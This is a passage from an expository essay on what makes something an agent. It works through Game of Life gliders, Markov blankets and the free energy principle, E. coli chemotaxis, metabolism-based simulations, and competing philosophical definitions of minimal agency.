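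Precariousness also doesn't explain why survival should be the standard. A flame's activity keeps it burning for now, but it also uses up the wax, which eventually puts the flame out. Both effects follow from what a flame is, so we need a further reason to call only the first a success. Pacific salmon raise the same problem among living things. They stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If all of a salmon's goals came from keeping itself alive, spawning would be a mistake.

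Defenders can answer that the self-maintaining organisation includes successive generations, so spawning helps to continue it. That would explain how spawning can be a goal for a salmon that dies afterwards, but it weakens the original argument, which held that goals belong to the individual because its own existence is at stake.

A system should also be able to fall short of a standard without ceasing to exist. The anatomist Xavier Bichat remarked that rocks and planets do not fall ill, and Soto and Sonnenschein take the difference between health and disease as a sign that living things have norms. Autopoiesis alone does not explain this difference, because a feverish cat produces itself just as a healthy one does until it dies. Some later writers therefore also require *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect a drift towards breakdown and counteract it in time.

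## A glider in the Game of Life: where an agent ends and its environment begins

Most definitions of agency apply to a system that somebody has already picked out. Franklin and Graesser, for example, ask whether a program senses its environment, and Kenton and colleagues begin with a list of variables. But natural systems don't come with their boundaries already drawn. A spider feels a struggling fly through its web much as people feel things through their fingertips, so it is debatable whether the web is part of the spider. Flint avoided such questions by not separating an optimiser from what it optimises, but anyone who wants to say which things are agents has to answer them.

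The problem is easier to study in a world with fully known laws. The mathematician John Conway invented one, called the Game of Life. It is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells follow the same two rules at once:

- a live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies;
- a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours, and otherwise stays dead.

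A single live cell or a pair vanishes at the first step, as Gardner (1970) notes in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Four live cells in a square, called a block, stay as they are forever. Each has three live neighbours, and no dead cell around them has more than two. Five live cells can form a *glider*:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
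###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At each step two cells die, two come to life and three stay live. After four steps the glider has its original shape again, one cell down and one to the right. After eight steps, none of the five cells that were live at the start is still live.

The cells themselves stay in place, like the bulbs in a scrolling sign. Someone who knows the state of every cell can predict everything that will happen without the concept of a glider, though the concept makes prediction much quicker. Dennett used the Game of Life to make this point in "Real Patterns". But a glider's usefulness for prediction does not determine which cells belong to it.

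### Beer's glider

The roboticist Randall Beer has used the glider as a simple model of autopoiesis, or self-production, since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he explains that the five live cells need the cells around them to be dead in order to produce the glider's next stage, because an extra live neighbour could kill a live cell or bring a dead one to life. What happens to those dead cells depends in turn on the live ones. Beer therefore counts the dead neighbours as part of the glider and treats them as its boundary, which brings the total to 22 cells.

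Another 24 cells surround these 22. Each can be live or dead, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer tried them all, with the rest of the grid empty. A glider alternates between two shapes, ignoring rotations and mirror images. One shape survives the next step in 72,440 of the surroundings and the other in 22,496, so for each shape over 99.5 per cent of the surroundings are fatal.

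Maturana and Varela used the term *cognitive domain* for all the interactions a system can go through without losing its identity. The term does not imply thought, and Beer suggests "domain of interactions" as a more neutral name. The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes by their effect on it. Two have no effect, one disrupts its sequence of shapes but not its direction, two send it back the way it came, and one makes it turn a corner. These classes follow entirely from what a glider needs in order to remain a glider, and none corresponds to food or predators.

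When Beer let the surroundings change by the ordinary rules, only 4,458 of the 72,440 arrangements that left the glider intact after one step also left it intact after two, and 2,241 left it intact beyond ten.

Beer calls the glider an agent in passing but does not argue that it is one. He does say that its organisation makes some surroundings good for it and others bad. Ezequiel Di Paolo had called for adaptivity as well as autopoiesis, because under autopoiesis alone, no condition is better or worse for a system than another unless it destroys the system. Beer replied that surroundings which leave a glider in different states also leave it more or less vulnerable to whatever comes next. This is true, but the glider does nothing to reduce its vulnerability. An undisturbed glider switches between the sturdier shape and the more fragile one at every step, whatever lies ahead.

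Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul's later study, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, uses the glider's own organisation to work out which surroundings it can survive. It starts with a network of 352 processes and traces which ones make which others possible. In each process, a small arrangement of cells determines the next state of the cell in the middle. The researchers therefore don't have to decide separately what counts as fatal, as Ashby did when he set limits for the magnets in his homeostat. But they concede that the result still depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, and an observer who counted it as surviving if it re-formed immediately afterwards would set different limits.

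*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the block, like the glider, meets both conditions for autopoiesis. In a 1990s discussion of the same patterns in the newsletter The Observer, Conor Doherty denied that the block was really autopoietic, writing that it had nothing like a metabolism and was "More like a rock". But a live cell in a block stays live only because its neighbours are live, so in the Game of Life even a rock-like pattern has to be remade at every step. The Game of Life is therefore poorly suited to studying the difference between a rock and a biological cell, though it is still useful for studying boundaries.

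### Entities that move

The usual formal model of an agent has one set of variables for the agent and another for its environment, both fixed in advance. Biehl rejects this as too restrictive, and the glider shows why. If we define the agent as the cells in a particular 5-by-5 square, the glider leaves that square completely after about 20 steps. With a different starting pattern, the glider might never have formed, but the variables for those cells would still exist. A region large enough to hold the glider's whole journey would be mostly empty grid.

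One could instead pick out the gliders at each step and match them with those at the next. But if two gliders collide and one comes out, this method doesn't determine which of the two it is, or whether it is a new one. Biehl avoids the matching by defining an entity as a pattern across both space and time, which specifies the states of certain cells at certain steps. The cells can differ from one step to the next.

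To test whether the parts of a pattern make one another more probable, as his definition of an entity requires, Biehl takes one way of dividing the pattern into parts and calculates

log₂ [*p*(whole) / (*p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) × …)].

Suppose that the first half of a glider's path occurs in one grid out of 100, the second half also in one out of 100, and both together in one out of 500. If the halves were unrelated, they would occur together in only one grid out of 10,000. They occur together 20 times as often as that, which gives about 4.3 bits. Biehl repeats this calculation for every possible division of the pattern and keeps the lowest result, which must be above zero for the pattern to count as an entity. Two unrelated gliders at opposite ends of the grid do not count as one entity, because dividing the pattern between them gives zero.

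This takes a lot of calculation, since even ten cells can be divided into groups in about 116,000 ways. Biehl's worked examples have just two variables, and he says larger systems would need significant approximations.

He then defines action and perception for these entities. Roughly, an entity acts if the same surroundings would have allowed it to continue differently. It perceives if entities with the same past continue differently in different surroundings. Surroundings that have the same effect count as the same perception. This grouping extends Beer's classes to worlds that involve chance. Biehl agrees that an agent must also pursue goals, but does not define goals. His definitions can therefore determine where a candidate agent begins and ends, but not whether it is an agent.

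### Markov blankets and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston draws the boundary using statistics. If *i* stands for the variables inside a system and *e* for those outside, then a set of variables *b* is a *Markov blanket* between them if

*p*(*i*, *e* | *b*) = *p*(*i* | *b*) × *p*(*e* | *b*).

In other words, once someone knows *b*, learning about the outside tells them nothing more about the inside.

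Suppose the weather is cold half the time, an outdoor thermometer reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a heater does what the thermometer indicates 90 per cent of the time. The heater is then on in cold weather with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and in warm weather with probability 0.18, so the weather is a good guide to the heater. But if the thermometer reads "cold", the heater is on with probability 0.9 whatever the weather. The thermometer is a Markov blanket between the two.

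Friston divides the Markov blanket into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer trace the central claim of his *free energy principle* to a 2013 paper. The claim is that if a system has a Markov blanket and its states settle into stable long-run frequencies, it "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity".

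The argument begins with the fact that such a system spends most of its time in a small share of its possible states, as a fish spends nearly all of its time in water. Friston calls an improbable state surprising, and measures surprise as −ln *p*(*b*). The inside is related to the outside only through the blanket, so one can also interpret the state of the inside as a guess, *q*, about the outside. Free energy adds the surprise to the error in the guess:

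*F* = −ln *p*(*b*) + *D*.

*D* measures how far *q*(*e*) is from the true probabilities *p*(*e* | *b*), and is zero if the guess is right. The thermometer reads "cold" half the time, so the surprise of that reading is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Given that reading, the weather is cold with probability 0.9, so a guess of 0.9 gives a free energy of 0.69, while a guess of 0.5 raises it to 1.20.

According to Friston, the system changes as if it were keeping free energy low. The inside seems to infer what is happening outside, and the active variables seem to act to keep the system in its usual states. Di Paolo and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment that Ashby published in 1962. Ashby imagined letting a large system with unchanging laws settle down, then dividing it in two and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The organism would seem remarkably good at surviving whatever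 the environment did to it. Di Paolo and colleagues think neither argument makes clear whether the boundary is really there or only in the observer's description.

### Too many blankets or too few

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", a tool for reasoning about a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only the first kind, and that the second requires further philosophical assumptions.

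In the heater example, suppose the weather cools a wall and the thermometer measures the wall. The wall is now also a blanket, with the thermometer and heater on one side and the weather on the other. A longer chain would contain still more blankets, and the formula does not determine which of them is the edge of the heating system. A defender of the principle can accept that blankets belong to models and claim only that the models are useful. This position is reasonable and close to Dennett's, but it means that people who disagree about which model to use cannot settle where an agent ends by finding a blanket.

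Physical systems may also have fewer Markov blankets than Friston's argument needs. Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai argued in 2021 that his 2013 derivation had technical faults. According to Di Paolo and colleagues, the three pointed out that the term "Markov blanket" covered two independent conditions. The first is that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. The second is that the system's long-run frequencies satisfy the formula above. A system can meet one without the other, since two variables that never interact directly can still become correlated over time. Friston and colleagues replied that these observations concerned an early formulation of the principle.

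Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied systems with linear laws and weak connections, which are simple enough to solve exactly. They found that the principle's assumptions fail for this broad class, except where the agent and environment influence each other fully symmetrically. This exception doesn't help much, because a cat usually affects a mouse quite differently from how the mouse affects the cat. In response, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa worked out when limited connections between variables produce a blanket. Researchers therefore need to check each case for a blanket, whereas earlier work had often assumed there was one.

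Di Paolo and colleagues object that even a genuine blanket would not be the boundary of a living thing. Gravity and ionising radiation reach the inside of a cell without the membrane regulating them, and a cell can survive some of these influences, which counts against the view of some writers that the membrane is the cell's blanket. The cell also produces its membrane, whereas Friston's argument assumes that the blanket exists. Di Paolo and colleagues add that living things change in ways that alter which variables matter, as when an infant goes from crawling to walking, and that a system with fixed long-run frequencies cannot have such a history.

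A related problem arises when gliders collide. Biehl notes that Friston's 2013 method, like others that look for structures one step at a time, does not identify which glider is which afterwards. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead have since proposed a method that lets the same particle belong to the inside, the blanket or the outside at different times, so that a blanket can follow a moving object such as the flame on a burning fuse. This makes the definition more flexible but does not show that what the blanket surrounds is an agent.

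A stone also seems to have a Markov blanket. Heat reaches its middle only through its outer layers, and the stone stays much the same for centuries. Friston acknowledged in 2013 that distinguishing an organism from a petrified stone takes more than resistance to disorder. Other critics mention the candle flame, or two pendulum clocks that fall into step because they hang from the same beam. Vibrations in the beam are enough to explain this, though one could also say that each clock infers what the other is doing.

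*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes inert things, which have no active variables, from active ones. It reserves apparent agency for "strange" things, which can be described as inferring their own actions. This at least means that a thing needs more than a Markov blanket to be an agent. But a stone warmed by the sun heats the ground at night, so it is inert only if we decide not to count heating the ground as acting.

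### Individuals by degrees

David Krakauer and colleagues take another approach in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), defining individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. One can calculate how much information any proposed collection carries forward, so individuality is a matter of degree. An individual doesn't need a membrane, and one individual can exist inside another, as a bee does in a hive.

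If *S* is the present state of the proposed individual, *S*′ its next state and *E* the present state of its environment, three of the quantities they use are

- *I*(*S*; *S*′), how much the present state tells us about the next one;
- *I*(*S*; *S*′ | *E*), how much it tells us if we already know the environment;
- *I*(*E*; *S*′ | *S*), how much the environment adds if we already know the present state.

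A weathervane in gusty wind scores low on the second measure, because someone who knows the wind learns nothing more from where the vane pointed before. The two measures can also differ. Suppose a lamp has a single button that switches it between on and off, and someone presses it at random half the time. If we know only whether the lamp is on now, we can't predict its next state better than chance, so the first measure is zero. If we also know whether someone is pressing the button, we can predict the next state exactly, and the second measure is one bit. Krakauer and colleagues treat such differences as different forms of individuality. The first measure corresponds to an organismal form and the second to a colonial one, while a third form depends mainly on the environment.

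A stone also scores well on this measure. If it could have had any of eight shapes and keeps the one it has, its present shape carries three bits of information about its next shape. This is less of a problem for a definition of individuality than for a definition of agency, because a stone is plausibly an individual. Some versions of the boundary problem remain, however, because someone still has to propose which parts to group together, and a glider would move out of a fixed group of cells.

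In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025) return to the Game of Life with a similar comparison. They call a system self-determining when its own state influences what it does next more than the environment does, and they consider this necessary but not sufficient for agency. A glider in an empty grid keeps moving on its own. But if every arrangement of the 24 cells around it is equally likely, the surroundings nearly always destroy it at the next step, whichever shape it is in.

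## A swimming bacterium: from self-maintenance to action

Unlike a glider, many bacteria change course in response to their surroundings. *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims towards sugars and some amino acids and away from certain poisons. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*, or movement guided by chemicals. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient a widely accepted example of agency.

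### How E. coli climbs a gradient

An E. coli cell is about two micrometres long. It swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella, each with its own rotary motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight line. This *run* typically lasts about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a more or less random direction.

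The cell tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer, although the cell cannot aim at the sugar. Suppose runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds, runs down it last 1 second, both directions are equally likely, and the cell swims 20 micrometres a second. The cell then advances 30 micrometres on an upward run and moves back 20 on a downward run, for an average gain of 5 micrometres per run. Including the time spent tumbling, it advances nearly 4 micrometres a second, or more than 100 times its own length every minute.

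The signal begins at receptors, proteins that span the cell's membrane. Inside the cell they control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When sugar binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Another protein quickly strips the phosphate from any CheY that still carries one, so the motors keep turning anticlockwise and the run continues.

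If that were the whole mechanism, a cell surrounded by sugar would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming away from the richest spot. A slower reaction prevents this. One enzyme steadily adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. The tags make CheA more active, and active CheA speeds up their removal. When the sugar rises and CheA becomes less active, tags build up until CheA returns to its usual activity, even though the sugar is still there. This takes seconds or, after a large rise, minutes. Until then, the tags reflect the concentration a moment ago, while the sugar bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration.

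Suppose the concentration rises by 2 units every second, and the tags close half the gap between past and present each second. The gap is 1 after the first second, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2 while the rise continues. If the concentration stops rising, the gap halves every second and the cell is soon tumbling at its usual rate. The torpedo that corrected half its error each second lagged behind a moving ship in the same way. The torpedo would have done better without the lag, but the bacterium needs it, because the gap is its only sign that the sugar is increasing.

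Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the gradient exists in space only for an observer. The bacterium senses just one quantity, which rises and falls as its flagella turn, and nothing in the cell registers the bacterium's location.

### Three conditions and a definition

Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient. *Individuality* means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings without relying on an observer. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of its interactions with its surroundings. *Normativity* means that it acts according to goals or norms that come from its own organisation. They apply the conditions to five cases.

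| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the container keeps the gas together. In osmosis, molecules cross the cell's membrane without the cell doing anything, even if the result benefits the cell. The tremor comes from the person's own body and uses its energy, but none of the person's norms govern it.

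Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state. Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed a soaring bird as passive because the energy comes from the air. Barandiaran and colleagues think that gliding is an action, since small movements of the wings change where the wind carries the bird. They therefore define asymmetry by who changes the conditions of the exchange, whoever supplies the energy. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment, then

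d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*),

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*),

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*).

The first two equations describe how the system and its environment affect each other, which is true of a stone as well as a bird. *p* stands for some of the conditions that govern these effects, such as the angle of the bird's wings or the direction in which a bacterium's motors turn. In the third equation, the system changes these conditions from within, at least at certain times. The environment typically doesn't change them, though it may by accident.

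Their full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. A system is an agent in a particular kind of exchange with its environment if

- its processes form a network in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation;
- its environment consists of the outside processes that can affect the network and that the network affects;
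- the network needs certain conditions that depend on that environment;
- it changes the constraints on the exchange in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

The bacterium's network is the closed organisation of enzymes, membrane and ribosomes that distinguishes a cell from a flame. By swimming, the cell changes which patch of water supplies it with the sugar that keeps the network going. The same cell can be an agent when it swims and not be one when water seeps through its membrane.

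The definition does not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the network to consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits, so a person can act to preserve a way of living as well as a body. A robot usually does not meet the definition, because its parts hold together mechanically and its designer sets its standards of success.

As worded, however, the definition may include the candle. Its melting, vaporising and burning depend on one another, and its flame shapes the cup of wax that feeds it. The definition excludes the candle only if "adaptive" means more than "helpful to the system".

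### Better and worse

One of the three, Ezequiel Di Paolo, had already proposed a stricter meaning. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he argued that a cell either produces itself or does not, so autopoiesis alone distinguishes the living from the dead but not better from worse.

Suppose a bacterium dies when its store of energy falls below 20 units. One cell has 60 units and is gaining more, while another has 60 and is losing them. Both produce themselves equally well for now, but the second will die if it keeps losing energy. A cell that merely produces itself would do nothing about the loss until it broke down.

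An *adaptive* system, in Di Paolo's sense, distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limit of survival from changes that take it further away, and counteracts the dangerous ones before it reaches the limit. He therefore divided an action into phases, in which the system senses a negative tendency, activates its response, reverses the tendency and then switches the response off. The candle flame is not adaptive because it does nothing to find more wax when the wax runs low.

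Adaptivity alone would not make something an agent either. A thermostat counteracts a fall in temperature before the pipes freeze, but it does not depend on the pipes. Di Paolo's view requires both self-production, which gives the system something to lose, and adaptivity, which lets it respond.

### Food that a cell cannot digest

E. coli's receptors may detect chemicals whether or not the cell is short of energy. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that E. coli swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise, and so cannot use for energy or as building material. It also failed to approach some chemicals that it metabolised extensively, and some mutants could still metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it, and most later researchers assumed that chemotaxis works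 independently of metabolism.

A bacterium that swims up a gradient of a useless chemical spends energy and gets no food. Its receptors and motors work as usual, but it has failed by the standard of its own survival. Normativity requires that a system can function normally and still fail in this way. Soto and Sonnenschein likewise say that acting towards a goal includes the possibility of failing.

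The cell can fail without being mistaken. It would be mistaken only if it took the chemical for food, and its swimming doesn't show that it takes the chemical for anything. A sceptic can add that the receptors were never "for" food. A reply would have to appeal to what the receptors contribute to survival, or to why natural selection kept them.

Adler's results also create a problem for the 2009 definition. Its "yes" in the last row covers only bacteria whose metabolism influences their swimming, because Barandiaran and colleagues require the system as a whole to regulate its behaviour. In their view, a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts on the agent like an outside constraint. If E. coli's receptors and motors work independently of its metabolism, they look like such a subsystem, and the textbook example of a bacterial agent may fail the definition.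 Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask what to say about useful reflexes that operate independently of the rest of an organism.

Later experiments suggest that bacteria's attraction to chemicals sometimes depends on metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews evidence that another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, ignores chemicals that closely resemble its foods but are useless to it. If experimenters stop it from metabolising one food, it loses its attraction to that food only. Even in E. coli, attraction to oxygen depends on the cell using the oxygen. Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that E. coli swims towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had found no attraction.

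### Simulated cells that steer by their metabolism

Egbert and colleagues asked how much a cell could do if its metabolism controlled its swimming directly, without receptors or a separate signalling pathway. They modelled metabolism as one kind of molecule, a catalyst that makes more of itself using an energy source and a raw material. The catalyst gradually breaks down, so it disappears unless the cell keeps finding both.

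A simulated cell's chance of tumbling is proportional to its concentration of catalyst. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a starving one swims at random until it reaches a place where it can make more catalyst. Unlike real E. coli, these cells don't compare present and past concentrations.

Egbert and colleagues put 100 such cells at regular intervals in a square, 200 units on each side, and ran six experiments:

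- Energy and raw material were both most concentrated around one point, and the cells gathered there.
- A second pair of foods, spread evenly at half the peak concentration of the first, kept the cells tumbling wherever they were, so they no longer gathered.
- Cells collected in two corners with different foods. When a chemical that blocked the use of one food was added everywhere, they left that corner but still gathered in the other.
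- In a uniform supply of food, cells moved away from a chemical that disrupted their metabolism, although they had no receptor for it.
- One necessary ingredient was available only in a strip on the left. The food on the right attracted only cells that had already visited the strip.
- Energy increased in one direction and raw material in another, with a poison concentrated around one point. Over 50 trials, the cells collected where the combination let their metabolism run well, and not simply where either resource was most plentiful.

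The first four results match behaviour that biologists have observed in bacteria. The last two show why Egbert and colleagues object to calling a chemical an "attractant" without saying for which cell and when. A cell guided by its metabolism can also respond appropriately to a poison that none of its ancestors ever met.

The model is a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand so that the cells would show the behaviour of interest, and they left out the energy that swimming uses. They did not run the same experiments on cells whose steering did not depend on their metabolism, so we cannot tell from the results which kind of steering works better.

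Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simulated behaviour that responded only to the surroundings with behaviour that responded only to metabolism, and found situations in which the basic form of each failed to prolong survival. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively. Experiments suggest that the bacteria *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* use both kinds of chemotaxis at once.

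A cell that senses only its surroundings may stay with a sugar it cannot use. A cell that senses only its metabolism may stay with mediocre food and miss better food nearby, as in the second experiment of 2010. Steering by metabolism therefore prevents the first kind of failure but not the second.

### What it means for sugar to matter

Barandiaran and colleagues use the term *sense-making* for the process by which events acquire value for an agent. A fall in sugar matters to the cell because it threatens the cell's organisation, and the cell acts to counter the threat. In this way, they say, an agent makes sense of its situation and has its own perspective. Others in the tradition of Jonas and Varela describe even the simplest living system as a subject for which things matter.

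Critics object that this reads a point of view into chemistry. "Sugar matters to the bacterium" can mean that sugar affects whether the bacterium survives, which is true whether or not the bacterium has a point of view. It can also mean that sugar seems good to the bacterium, or that going without it seems bad. The facts about metabolism support the first claim, but the word "subject" suggests the second.

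In the 2010 simulation, what attracts a cell depends on its needs and its history, so the language of sense-making fits its behaviour well. Yet few people would suppose that anything matters to a few equations. Defenders can reply that the simulated cells are not really precarious, because the computer keeps running whatever happens to the numbers that represent the catalyst. This is a fair reply about the simulation, but someone who built the same reactions into a real droplet would still need a reason to think that the droplet had a point of view.

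A defender might say that sense-making was never about experience, and that a perspective is just a pattern of relevance set by what a system needs. That would answer the critics, but "subject" would then mean much less than it usually does. Soto and Sonnenschein do not argue this way. They name sentience as a salient characteristic of organisms, but the reasons they give, such as the need to find food and avoid being eaten, support only the claim that organisms are precarious.

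The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a kind of agency that avoids the dispute. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he argues that agency evolved before perception and thought, and that an organism can act without representing anything or being conscious. Action requires only coordinated, functional behaviour by the whole organism that issues from its own central capacities. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating its many tiny hairs, can act in this sense. An animal's digestion is functional too, but it doesn't count as action because it happens inside the animal and isn't behaviour by the whole animal.

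Burge's norms are standards for performing a function well, and an organism can meet or miss them without having any idea of them. On this account, swimming towards an indigestible chemical can be a failed action even if the cell neither takes it for food nor minds its absence. Burge also does not require metabolism to guide the swimming moment by moment, so Adler's bacteria have a stronger claim to agency under his account than under that of Barandiaran and colleagues. It is hard to decide, however, what counts as a "central capacity" in a cell with no nervous system. A bacterium plausibly acts if the signalling pathway that coordinates its motors is enough, but if the capacity has to draw on more of the cell, it is again unclear whether the swimming is an action or only a reflex.

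### Does every condition depend on a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding whether something is an agent requires choices that the system does not determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. They split the account of Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions, treating adaptivity separately, and argue that each condition depends on a frame.

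Judging whether a system is an individual requires choosing where to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Judging whether a system is the source of its actions also involves a choice. Abel and colleagues cite a causal test by Kenton and colleagues, whose result depends on which variables the causal diagram includes.

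We need a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones, because every system fits some goal. For example, one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing every observer that it is a rock.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. E. coli changes its behaviour when the sugar rises, so it seems adaptive. It can also be described as following one fixed rule, "tumble less when sugar rises", and under that description it never adapts.

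Barandiaran and colleagues had in effect replied to the claim about boundaries years earlier, by arguing that leaving boundaries to observers leads to a regress. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument. Scientists can also find out which of a bacterium's processes sustain one another and which would stop if separated from the rest. A scientist who included the lamp over the microscope in this network would be wrong, because the lamp does not depend on the cell.

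This reply still leaves open how much dependence is enough and over what length of time. Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a variable or as one of the conditions *p*. If the modeller treats the direction of the bacterium's motors as part of *S*, the third equation and the asymmetry both disappear.

But the need for choices does not make the answer arbitrary. Abel and colleagues claim that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different sources of action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. They do not show that this happens for every system. Perhaps a thermostat counts as an agent in only some reasonable frames, while all of them distinguish a bacterium from a stone. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof, and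 leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible. They suggest that frames might be chosen by how well they help people predict or explain, which would bring the question back to Dennett's view.

### Acting on what has not happened yet

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that Barandiaran and colleagues set the threshold for agency too low. They separate four properties that other accounts often treat as one. A system has *autonomy* if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and *goal-directedness* if it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival. It has *agency* only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures, through an organisation that arises within the system. It has *open-endedness* if it can also change what its possible futures are, for example by developing new ways to sense and act. Some living systems could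 therefore be autonomous and goal-directed without being agents.

Soto and Sonnenschein similarly require an agent to anticipate outcomes while choosing among options. They hold that only cells can express minimal agency, so they evidently do not think anticipating and choosing require a brain.

Anticipation requires more than Di Paolo's adaptivity. A cell that swims away because its energy is falling responds to a decline that has already begun. To anticipate the decline, it would have to respond to an earlier sign, such as a fall in the surrounding sugar while its energy is still high. E. coli's chemical memory allows something like this, since it keeps the cell swimming in the same direction when a rise in sugar over the last few seconds makes a further rise likely. The cell may still swim past the richest spot, because it is guided by a past trend.

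Whether this is enough depends on what "in the light of possible futures" means. If a mechanism that exploits a reliable trend qualifies, many bacteria are agents. A torpedo that leads its target also exploits a trend, so the requirement that the anticipation arise from the system's own organisation has to exclude it. If an agent must instead compare several futures, a bacterium probably fails, since it has only one response to rising sugar and nothing suggests it weighs that response against another.

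The anticipatory requirement also favours the cell's receptors, whereas the 2009 definition favours its metabolism. A bacterium guided only by its metabolism acts on its own needs, but it can respond to food and poison only after they have affected it. Receptors can detect a chemical before the cell takes any in, so they can also draw the cell towards a sugar that it will never digest.

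## A white blood cell chasing a bacterium: whether agency explains anything in biology

In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a neutrophil, a type of human white blood cell, through a microscope. The neutrophil crawls between red blood cells after a single bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The bacterium zigzags, and the neutrophil turns to follow it and eventually catches and engulfs it. Ball (2023) opens his survey, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, with this film. He finds it nearly impossible to watch without seeing a predator and its prey, each trying to outmanoeuvre the other.

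Biologists understand the chemistry of the chase fairly well. Bacteria begin their proteins with a modified amino acid that human cells use only in their mitochondria. Fragments of these proteins leak out and spread, so they are most concentrated near the bacterium. The neutrophil has receptors for them all over its surface. On the side where more fragments bind, protein filaments grow and push the membrane outwards, while the opposite side contracts and follows. A difference of about one per cent between the two sides is enough to guide the cell. A neutrophil can compare concentrations across its own body, whereas E. coli is much smaller and has to compare them over time.

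The bacterium in the film, *Staphylococcus aureus*, has no flagella and cannot swim, so its zigzags must come from the fluid and cells that jostle it. Viewers are right that the neutrophil is following the bacterium, but the bacterium is not trying to escape.

### Triangles with motives

People readily see motives in movement. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film in purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described people, often two men fighting over a woman, though a couple saw birds.

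Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as people, and almost everyone described the large triangle as aggressive. A third group watched the film backwards and still mostly saw people, though their stories varied more.

The experiment shows that an impression of purpose is weak evidence that the moving thing has a purpose, though the impression can still be right. In Rogers's film it is half right, and telling which half requires knowing how neutrophils and bacteria work.

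### Two motives and four concepts

Samir Okasha's *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some believe that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from other biological things such as organs and species. Others find it useful to treat organisms as if they were agents. For example, an ornithologist may ask how many eggs a bird "should" lay to raise the most young, without supposing that the bird calculates this.

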